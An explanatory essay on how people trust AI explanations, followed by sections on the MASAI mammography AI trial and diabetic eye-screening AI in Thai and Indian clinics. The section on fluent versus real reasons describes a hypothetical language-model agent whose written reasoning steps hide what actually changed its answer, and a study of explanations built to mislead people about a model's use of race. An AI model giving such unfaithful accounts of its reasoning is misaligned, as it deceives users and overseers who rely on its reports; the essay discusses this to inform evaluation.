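The researchers also tested an interface that, when the AI was unsure, highlighted the best evidence for the opposite answer as well as for the AI's own. People then agreed less with the AI's doubtful answers, as the researchers had hoped, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting an answer helps only if the person can find a better one, which the formula above accounts for with *s*.

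Participants still liked some of the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the two-sided explanations with highlights chosen by a human expert said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores. On the LSAT questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. A company that judged its explanations by customer satisfaction would have considered these a success.

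### Accurate explanations that mislead

The explanations in these experiments were meant to help people, whereas *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) used explanations designed to deceive them while closely matching the model's decisions. The researchers asked 47 law students which facts a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or reoffend. The students wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that relied on race and gender, and wrote several simplified versions of it as short lists of if-then rules. Each list matched the model's predictions for at least 97% of defendants.

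Forty-one of the students saw either the model's real rules or one of the lists, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Only 9% of those who saw the real rules said yes, as did 10% of those whose list included race, gender, jail terms and court dates. Among students whose list left out race and gender but included the other two, 88% said yes. Each group had only about ten students, so one person's answer could move a figure by about ten points, but the gap is much larger than that.

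A list without race can match a model that uses race because other facts about a person carry much of the same information. If everyone in the north of a town is white and everyone in the south is black, a rule that refuses bail to southerners will match every decision of a model that refuses bail to black defendants, but it will hide the model's use of race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can mislead in this way even when it never disagrees with the model. They had warned the students that the lists described only correlations, but the warning evidently had little effect.

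Jacovi and Miller judge whether trust is warranted by checking whether it changes when the system does. The trust here clearly fails that test, because it rose from 9% to 88% while the model stayed the same. As a remedy, Lakkaraju and Bastani propose letting people ask for different explanations, including one that separates defendants by race. Six other students tried this and only one trusted the model, though six people are too few to settle much.

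### The effort of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people accept wrong answers, even when the explanation could have warned them, because checking it often isn't worth the effort. In earlier experiments, reading the AI's explanation of a comprehension question took about as much effort as reading the passage, and checking its calorie estimates for each ingredient in a meal was about as hard as estimating the whole meal. If checking an explanation takes 50 seconds, a person with a one-minute task may as well do it herself or just accept the answer, but on a ten-minute task, checking instead of doing the work herself saves her more than nine minutes.

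The researchers tested this in five studies, in which 731 participants worked on mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people who saw explanations followed the AI's wrong answers as often as people who didn't, as in the earlier work. On harder mazes, explanations reduced this over-reliance, and they reduced it more when they were easier to understand. People also followed fewer wrong answers when the researchers paid more for correct ones.

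So builders can reduce over-reliance by making answers easier to check. But mazes suit this argument unusually well, because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it runs into a wall. A patient told that a model suspects cancer because of a dark patch on her skin can look at the patch, but looking won't tell her whether the model is right.

Another approach is to force people to think before they rely on the AI. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment with cognitive forcing functions, such as making users wait for the AI's advice or commit to their own answer before they see it. These reduced over-reliance compared with explanations alone. But people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

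Vasconcelos and colleagues add that participants in that experiment also followed correct advice less often. If a prompt lowers agreement with correct and incorrect advice by the same amount, the effect shown in the table at the start of this section is reversed, and users of a mostly reliable system make more mistakes than before. Forcing people to think makes most sense where the AI's errors are serious and users are reasonably likely to catch them.

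Asking users to correct a system can also distort their view of it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, had people review a simulated program that drew boxes around objects in pictures. Those who had to adjust the boxes trusted the program less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Participants in every group thought the program was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed. Another task, choosing the words that best indicated a paragraph's topic, was partly a matter of opinion. In that task, correcting the program did not lower trust or perceived accuracy, and people thought the program was improving when it wasn't.

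These results are slightly at odds with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people were more willing to use a forecasting model if they could adjust it. Perhaps adjusting a forecast gives people a sense of control, while redrawing a misplaced box feels like fixing someone else's mistake. Whatever the reason, users' impressions changed even though the system didn't, so a builder can't treat those impressions as a measure of quality.

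### Limitations, evidence and experience

A builder can tell users in advance where the system fails, instead of explaining each answer. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) with 418 British adults, who judged 15 predictions from an AI that classifies skin lesions. With each prediction, they saw a melanoma score, a score for how closely the picture resembled the AI's training data, and a map of the areas that influenced the result. Before the task, some participants saw no examples, while others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. One group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's answer a great deal.

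The disclosure changed people's ratings of individual predictions somewhat, compared with having no examples, but did not reliably change their overall trust in the system. Their trust also did not become better calibrated as they worked through the 15 cases.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people see matter more than what they read beforehand. The set of 15 cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from the AI's measured performance, and the introductory information for only about 3% more. Part of the effect of the cases may come from how this gap is calculated. The AI was right more often in some sets than in others, so a trust rating of 70 out of 100 could be nearly correct for one set and badly wrong for another, even if participants didn't notice any difference in the AI's performance. The set of cases accounted for only about 6% of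 the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

It is also unsurprising that people did not learn from experience here, because they saw 15 predictions and never found out which lesions were cancerous. Most patients who photograph a mole with a phone also get a prediction without finding out whether it was right.

People who see outcomes can learn quickly. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI agents built on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the questions that tested advice, each team agreed on its own answer before seeing answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and a written explanation. The team then gave a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

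The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and an agent picked at random was right 59% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 82% of the time, more often than if they had always chosen the right agent. Teams rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Over the rounds, they went from choosing the right agent 27% of the time to 75% when the two agents disagreed.

Confidence scores helped these teams far less than they had helped Bansal and colleagues' crowd workers. Decisions that followed the scores were right only 52% of the time. The usefulness of a confidence score depends on how well it has been tested. Bansal and colleagues had corrected their AI's scores on the reviews to match how often it was right. Different people had built the agents these teams used, so 90% from one agent may not have meant the same as 90% from another.

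The written explanations had a mixed record too. Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. But many of the features that predicted which answer a team would choose were superficial, such as quotation marks and wording similar to the question's. The best predictors of a right answer were signs that the agent had understood the question and reasoned coherently. Only the use of evidence from the question strongly predicted both the team's choice and a right answer. This doesn't prove that citing evidence caused better decisions, since Gor and colleagues did not vary the explanations at random, and agents may cite clues more readily on questions that are easy for them.

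### Fluent reasons and real ones

A language model can write a plausible paragraph in support of almost any answer. Bansal and colleagues' LSAT experiment gives some idea of how people respond to such paragraphs. No program at the time could write reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so one of the researchers wrote a short, logical-sounding argument for each possible answer, including the wrong ones. Participants saw the argument for whichever answer the AI picked. When the AI was wrong, people did worse if they saw the argument than if they saw only a confidence score.

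Those arguments had nothing to do with how the AI reached its answers. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents what the model computes. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a critique of the whole field, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations of black-box models can never be fully faithful. If a simple explanation captured everything the model did, people could read it instead of the model, and there would be no black box to explain. So an explanation must leave something out, and readers usually can't tell what.

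An explanation can leave out much of a model and still be useful, just as a map is useful without showing everything. What it leaves out matters only if it bears on the decision at hand, as race did in the bail model.

Faithfulness is harder to judge when the model writes its own explanation. Many recent language models, often called reasoning models, write out a chain of steps before they answer. Those steps might show how the model reached its answer, or the model might have reached it for some other reason and produced steps to fit.

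One of the trivia questions illustrates the difference. It asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic error, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. Another correctly answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. A player can check the answers without knowing whether either agent really counted, because boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the element midway between them is element 7, nitrogen.

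Now suppose someone adds a remark to the question saying that a chemistry teacher thinks the answer is carbon. If an agent that used to answer nitrogen switches to carbon, but its written steps still discuss only atomic numbers, the steps leave out what changed its answer. An investigator can't find this omission by reading the steps more carefully, and has to change the input and see whether the answer changes.

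Unfaithful reasoning does no harm to the player who can count, because she can judge the argument on its merits. It matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how the agent will behave next week on questions nobody will check. An agent that copies its teacher will repeat the teacher's mistakes, while one that works out the answer won't, even though both might write the same steps.

### What users and builders can do with an explanation

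An explanation gives a user good reason to trust an answer if a wrong answer would probably have come with a worse explanation. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and a user checks each explanation against the facts she can see. If 90% of right answers pass her check but only 30% of wrong ones do, an answer that passes is right 92% of the time, and an answer that fails is right 36% of the time. If wrong answers pass as often as right ones, an answer has an 80% chance of being right whether or not it passes, though she may feel much more confident.

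Fluent prose does little to help users check an AI's answer, because it can accompany any answer, right or wrong. A quotation they can find in the document, a route they can trace or a sum they can redo helps more, provided the check is easy enough that they bother to do it. When users have no such check, as with most medical images, they have to base their trust on how the system has performed in tests. An on-screen explanation is then more likely to reassure them than to inform them.

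Builders are in a better position than users, since they can use an explanation as a clue and then run the model to check it. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who want the field to stop using explanations to win users' trust, accept that they are useful for debugging. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used one in a similar way when they needed an apartment that their model would get badly wrong for their experiment. They saw from the formula that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it was bound to overprice a small apartment with three. Participants could see that figure too, but it did not protect them from the model's mistake.

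A company selling that model could do the same before launch by collecting data on real apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, measuring the model's errors on them, and then either fixing the formula or warning users about such apartments. Its engineers would still have to run those tests rather than rely on explanations. Bansal and colleagues mention research in which explanations led even data scientists to overtrust models they were considering for use. An engineer who read only the flattering list of bail rules would have approved that model too. To find the problem, she would have had to change only the defendants' race in the data and see whether the model's decisions changed.

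## The MASAI trial: testing a mammography AI like a drug

Ng compared testing a black-box algorithm to testing a drug in a randomized trial. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a commercial AI mammogram reader this way on 105,934 women.

### What a trial adds to a test on stored images

Developers can test such software cheaply on old mammograms from women whose later health is on record. But if the software marks a spot that both radiologists passed as normal, nobody knows whether it was an early cancer, because nobody recalled the woman or took a biopsy. Old scans also can't show how radiologists would have responded to the software. They might have dismissed a correct warning, or looked less carefully at a scan because the software gave it a low score.

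A control group, screened over the same months without the software, shows what would have happened anyway. Comparing a clinic's results from before and after it starts using the software is less reliable, because the clinic's patients, staff and machines may have changed too. In a randomized trial, chance alone decides who goes into which group, so with enough people the groups end up alike in age and breast density, and also in things that nobody recorded.

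Researchers also have to fix the main outcome in advance, or they can pick a flattering one afterwards. If they measure 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless product, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. They can also pick a flattering cut-off. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies and found one whose researchers had chosen the cut-off using the same images on which they then measured performance.

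### How MASAI worked

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. This catches more cancers than a single reading but takes a lot of work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial that tested whether software could pick out the scans that need a second reader.

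Each woman had an ordinary mammogram at one of four sites in south-west Sweden. The hospital's image system then assigned her at random to a group, so neither she nor the person taking the pictures knew which group she was in. The radiologists did know, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read.

In the AI group, Transpara version 1.7 gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more, but radiologists saw the marks only after looking at the unmarked images. Radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, and the software analysed none of them.

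Among the first 80,000 women, the software failed to process 306 scans from the AI group. Those women had standard readings instead, but the researchers still counted them in the AI group. Dropping them would have undone some of the randomization, since scans that the software can't process may differ from the rest.

The trial team wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a scan was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk. This effect depends on the radiologist as much as on the software, so the trial had to test them together.

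### Detection and workload

The danger was that a lone reader would miss cancers. The existing programme found about 5 per 1,000 women, and the team could have halted the trial if the AI group's rate had fallen to 3. After screening about 80,000 women, radiologists had found 244 cancers in the AI group, or 6.1 per 1,000, and 203 in the control group, or 5.1 per 1,000. False alarms affected 1.5% of women in both groups. The AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44.3% fewer than the control group's 83,231. Lång and colleagues estimate that this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of reading.

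The saving was possible because cancer was far more common among women with the highest score than among those with low scores. Radiologists found cancer in 208 of the 2,875 women who scored 10, or one in 14. Among the 30,464 women who scored 1 to 7, they found six cancers, about one in 5,000.

At that stage, the difference in detection was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). It was clearer in the full trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports detection of 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. That is an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%).

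Finding more cancers helps women only if the extra cancers would have harmed them. The trial's primary outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next screening or within two years. Some were visible on the mammogram and others grew later. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

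Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the control group had 1.76. That was 82 cancers against 93, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

### What "non-inferior" means

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is no worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, whereas most drug trials test whether it is better. This design makes sense if the new treatment has some other advantage, such as less work for radiologists. MASAI's margin allowed at most 20% more interval cancers with AI than without it. Lång and colleagues say they weighed interval cancers against workload when choosing it. Statistics can't settle how many missed cancers an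 hour of a radiologist's time is worth, and a woman going for screening might have chosen a stricter margin.

The observed ratio was 1.55 ÷ 1.76, or 0.88. With so few interval cancers, chance could easily have moved it. A standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval uses only the two counts:

ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93))

The square root is about 0.15, so the limits are 0.88 divided and multiplied by about 1.35, or roughly 0.66 and 1.19. These are close to the published interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval lies below 1.20, so the AI group passed. The table compares this result with invented ones.

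| 95% interval for the ratio | Conclusion with a margin of 1.20 |
|---|---|
| 0.65 to 1.18 (MASAI) | Not much worse; possibly better, possibly slightly worse |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | Better |
| 0.65 to 1.25 | Unclear; could be worse by more than the margin |
| 1.05 to 1.15 | Worse, but by less than the margin |

MASAI narrowly showed non-inferiority. By the same approximation, it would have failed with three more interval cancers in the AI group, which would have raised the upper limit to about 1.23. At the actual upper limit of 1.18, AI-supported screening would lead to one extra interval cancer for about every 3,200 women, while at the lower limit of 0.65 it would prevent one for about every 1,600.

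News reports mostly gave a simpler account. AusDoc's headline, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, states the reduction as a fact. Hall (2026) writes of "significant decreases" in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study*, and ScreenPoint Medical, which sells Transpara, says in *MASAI RCT* (2026) that the software contributed to a 12% reduction. The AI group did have 12% fewer interval cancers, but the trial did not establish that the AI was the reason. The p-value was 0.41, so even if the software made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up in about 41% of such trials. A position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

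A much bigger trial could show whether AI lowers the rate. If the true drop is from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming it. MASAI had about 53,000 in each.

ScreenPoint Medical also mentions 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers, based on 43 cases in the AI group and 59 in the control group. The approximation gives an interval of 0.49 to 1.08 for the ratio, so this difference too could be chance. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive. The counts are encouraging because they all favor the AI group, but they come from the same 175 women, so they aren't independent confirmations.

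The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group (p = 0.031), while specificity was 98.5% in both. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), with both figures per 1,000. With the same 6.4 found at screening but as many interval cancers as the control group, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from extra cancers found at screening, and its value depends on how those cancers would have developed if they had not been found.

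### A larger study without randomization

PRAIM, a German study, was more than four times as large as MASAI and covered 12 screening sites, 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women whose scans at least one radiologist had read with AI support to 201,079 women whose radiologists had not used it.

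The software, Vara MG, labelled scans that it rated clearly normal. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, it showed her where to look and prompted her to reconsider. She had reached her own view before she saw the warning, as in the experiments that made people think before seeing an AI's advice. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

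The detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). But radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the software, and they seem to have used it more often on easy scans. The software rated 59% of scans in the AI group as normal and 53% in the other group. The researchers corrected for this by weighting the scans so that the groups matched on the software's rating and on who had read them.

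Before the correction, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.4 in the other, which makes it look as if the software caused unnecessary recalls. After weighting, the figures were 37.4 and 38.3. The weighting seems sensible, and when the researchers applied the same method to a comparison in which the AI could have had no effect, they found almost no effect. Still, weighting can balance only what researchers have measured. MASAI assigned women to its groups at random, so its raw rates could be compared directly.

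PRAIM is valuable mainly because it found a similar improvement in another country with different software and machines. It reported detection and recalls but not interval cancers, so it can't show whether AI-supported radiologists missed fewer dangerous cancers.

### What the extra cancers were

Randomization should have given MASAI's two groups nearly the same number of cancers. At screening, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but over the next two years that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The other 1.2 per 1,000 match cancers in the control group that were still undiagnosed when follow-up ended.

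Many of them would probably have turned up at the next screening, when they were larger and perhaps harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery that doesn't help the woman.

Cancers in situ, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, are a particular worry because some low-grade ones never progress. At MASAI's interim analysis, radiologists had found 60 in the AI group and 38 in the control group, a difference that Lång and colleagues acknowledge could be concerning. In PRAIM, the increase of one cancer per 1,000 women included 0.6 cancers in situ, and the increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance.

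The European position paper is more optimistic about MASAI. It treats the extra cancers found in the full trial as a sign of real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is a reasonable reading, although some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to cause harm. Later screening rounds should help to settle the question, because if the AI mostly finds cancers earlier, women in the AI group should have fewer left to find next time.

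No one knows yet whether AI-supported reading saves lives. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses had breast-cancer deaths or overdiagnosis as an endpoint.

It is also unclear how well the results would apply elsewhere. A Barcelona radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) notes that MASAI tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, and that its radiologists had moderate to high experience. The researchers did not record ethnicity, so they can't say whether the software works equally well for all ethnic groups. Even so, many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening, according to Lund University.

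### When the software changes

A drug company sells the same molecule after a trial, but a software company keeps updating its product. By the time MASAI's main result appeared, ScreenPoint Medical had released Transpara 2.1, with a changed architecture and more training data. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian scans.

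| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, cancers found at screening | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| Cancers found at screening that scored 10 | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers that scored 10 | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Radiologists' false alarms that scored 10 | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The new version was better on average, but almost all of the gain was on cancers that radiologists had found without it. It was no better at giving a top score to interval cancers, the basis of MASAI's primary outcome. Of the 200 interval cancers, 24 dropped from a score of 10 to something lower, and 23 rose to 10. Under MASAI's rules, the update would have left the 24 women whose scores dropped with one reader instead of two.

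Even the same version can produce different results in different places. ScreenPoint Medical had calibrated the scores so that each would apply to about a tenth of scans. In MASAI's interim analysis, only 7.2% of scans scored 10, compared with 10.1% of the Norwegian scans scored by the same version. A clinic that copied MASAI's cut-off could therefore do more or fewer double readings than expected, which is one reason to test purchased software on local patients.

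The FDA cleared version 2.1 through a route called 510(k). The company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, which usually doesn't require a randomized trial. FDA clearance of a program like this is therefore much weaker evidence than FDA approval of a drug, and Ng's comparison works only for software that has been through a trial.

A company normally has to make a new submission to the FDA before it releases a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the agency authorize planned changes in advance. The company submits a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the updates it intends to make, how it will test them, what results they must achieve and what risks they carry. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can release updates that stay within it without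 a new submission. For a mammography AI, a plan might allow retraining on images from another make of machine, as long as sensitivity and specificity on a fixed set of scans stay above stated limits.

This is a sensible compromise, because no company could run a trial with two years of follow-up for every update. But a fixed set of scans can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores. Lång and colleagues plan to keep MASAI's mammograms so that researchers can run later versions on them and compare the scores with what happened to the women. That would reveal whether an update had started to miss known cancers. It would reveal less about new marks on scans that nobody followed up. The team also wants clinics to monitor the software in use.

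Most products have no trial results. Sossavi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies published up to January 2024, covering about a million screens and nine commercial algorithms. Eleven of the studies were retrospective, and MASAI was the only randomized trial. The pooled results showed no change in cancer detection (a ratio of 1.01), while MASAI found a 29% increase. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used AI in quite different ways. Simulations on old scans also tend to undercount what AI can find, because a cancer that only the software detected may never have reached the records.

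### When the doctors change

The effect of an AI that reads mammograms also depends on how radiologists use it, and a successful trial may change how they use it. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could make radiologists rely on the software too much. A radiologist who has heard that AI-supported screening works may look less closely at a scan with a score of 2 than MASAI's radiologists did before the results were known.

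Doctors may also lose some of their skill. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. It was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop. MASAI's radiologists kept reading control scans without AI throughout the trial, which may have kept them in practice. Radiologists in a clinic that uses AI for every scan won't get that practice.

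Results from mammography may not apply to AI systems that give doctors broader advice. Sánchez found only one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a 2023 language model. Doctors with access to it scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.60). GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. In another trial that Sánchez cites, wrong advice from a language model misled doctors even though they had been trained to use AI.

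Newer models would probably score higher on the same cases, but the doctors in the GPT-4 trial gained almost nothing from access to a model that already diagnosed better than they did. A hospital that had looked at the model's score alone might have expected an improvement of up to 18 points instead of two.

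## Eye screening for diabetes: stating which images an AI can read

Ng suggested that builders state the conditions in which a system works, such as how bright an X-ray has to be. Some patients' images will always fall outside such limits. In the MASAI trial, the software failed to process a few hundred mammograms, and radiologists read those scans as usual. Programs that screen for diabetic eye disease reject a much larger share of photographs, in some clinics a fifth or more, so their safety depends heavily on what the clinic does with the patients whose photographs are rejected.

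Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors grade this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, as mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, the stage in which fragile new vessels grow. Patients can also develop macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. According to *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years. Laser treatment or injections greatly reduce the risk, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and refer those with moderate or worse disease to an eye doctor.

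### From a written limit to a refusal

A builder starts by writing down which patients, cameras and operators the AI is intended for. Engineers of driverless cars set similar limits on roads and weather, called an operational design domain. The entry rules of a Thai study of Google's software show how detailed these limits can be. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) accepted adults on the national diabetes registry who were due for screening. It excluded people who had previously been diagnosed with advanced retinopathy or macular oedema, had had laser treatment or surgery on the retina, or had another eye disease that already required a specialist.

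Builders need to state which cameras their AI can be used with, because cameras vary widely. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* reports that those in Thailand's national programme ranged from 2 to 18 megapixels. Software may also need particular views of the eye. The American program IDx-DR requires four photographs, two centred on the macula and two on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

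Image quality also depends on the operator. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), an Indian study, experienced optometrists trained for 15 days before they took photographs. Patients first sat in a dark room for at least two minutes so that their pupils would widen.

A busy nurse may not remember all this, so the software also checks each photograph, usually with a separate machine-learning model. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a model trained on photographs that two trainee eye specialists had labelled as readable or unreadable. The builder then chooses a cut-off. A strict one rejects photographs that a doctor could have read, while a lax one accepts photographs in which a blur or shadow may hide disease.

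Experts disagree about which photographs are readable, so they can't give the model an exact boundary to learn. In an urban screening programme, the share of photographs that human readers called unreadable ranged from 3% to 27%, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*.

The clinic also needs a rule for patients whose photographs fail the check. In the Indian programme that Brant and colleagues describe, the operator takes up to three photographs of each eye. If none is readable, the patient gets drops that widen the pupils. Anyone with an eye that the software still can't read goes to an eye doctor, just like someone whose photograph shows disease. Without such a rule, a patient could go home without a result and assume their eyes were healthy.

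### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

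*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested the software on 25,326 stored photographs from the Thai national programme. The software did very well, with a sensitivity of 96.9% for moderate or worse retinopathy and a specificity of 95.6%. But all the photographs were readable, so the test could not show how often the software would reject one in a working clinic.

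Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied that question in 11 Thai clinics. On regular visits over eight months, they watched nurses use the software and interviewed them. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. Ng mentions in *From Proof of Concept to Production*, his letter about the study, that nurses in some clinics left the ceiling lights on. Bright light shrinks the pupil, leaving a smaller opening through which to photograph the retina.

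A patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or paid leave. Nurses found this frustrating when they thought the eye looked healthy, and some wasted time retaking or editing pictures. The software ran on remote computers, so slow connections caused further delays. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

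The refusals were defensible. A blurred or dark area may hide any disease in that part of the retina, and a program that guessed would have sent some ill patients home. Google had set a reasonable limit for the software, but it had tied each refusal to an automatic referral, which sent some patients on unnecessary journeys. Beede writes in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that the team then had eye specialists review the rejected photographs alongside the patients' medical records instead. This spared some patients the journey without making the software less cautious.

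Google could have listed some of these problems in advance. A program that depends on remote computers needs both a fast connection and a sharp photograph, so the stated intended use should include the connection. The review *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* calls this requirement impractical and suggests that offline software may suit these countries better.

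The fieldwork took place alongside the larger study by Raumviboonsuk and colleagues, which screened 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave its result on the spot, but regional retina specialists also read every image so that they could catch cases the software missed.

Because each image was read twice, the researchers could also compare the software with the specialists, using a separate expert panel's verdict as the standard. For sight-threatening disease, the software's sensitivity was 91.4% and the specialists' was 84.8%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024). Specificity was about 95% for both. The software therefore missed fewer patients than the specialists who were checking its readings, and it did so in ordinary clinics rather than on archived images of good quality.

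The clinics referred 31.5% of patients because of signs of disease, unreadable images or poor eyesight. That is many referrals for a country with so few specialists. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, describes several advantages of the software, including better use of resources, as "implied but unproven".

### After 600,000 screenings in India

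Google's software, ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment), has since screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant and colleagues checked its results on 4,537 photographs, each from a different patient, drawn at random about once a quarter from 2019 to 2023. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph. For severe or proliferative disease, ARDA's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%.

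ARDA graded four patients with severe or proliferative disease as moderate. That grade was too low but still enough for a referral, so by the researchers' count no one with severe disease went without one. Only about half of the patients ARDA placed in the severe group belonged there, because severe disease affected just 3.7% of those with readable photographs.

ARDA rejected 947 photographs, or 20.9% of the sample, while the ophthalmologists found only 596 unreadable. It therefore rejected at least 351 photographs that specialists could read. Google had chosen a strict cut-off so that the software would grade disease from good pictures, and Brant and colleagues say each institution could in principle adjust it.

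The refusal rate was 32.5% for patients over 60 and 14.9% for everyone else. Pupils widen less and lenses grow cloudier with age, which probably explains much of the difference. A clinic with many elderly patients should therefore expect a refusal rate far above the average.

The results are encouraging, but most of the researchers had an interest in the product because they worked for Google, its sister company Verily or the hospital group that uses ARDA. They also left out photographs on which the three ophthalmologists could not agree, which are probably hard for software too. Still, Brant and colleagues believe their check of an approved eye-screening AI in use was the largest yet published. They also reported that the product rejected a fifth of the photographs, which a company that wanted only flattering figures would probably have left out.

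### Counting the patients the software refused

ARDA's sensitivity of 97.0% applies only to readable photographs. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 100 of them have diabetic eye disease. If the software cannot read the photographs of 200 people, 40 of whom have the disease, and detects 54 of the remaining 60 cases, its sensitivity is 90% on readable photographs, but it has detected only 54% of all cases.

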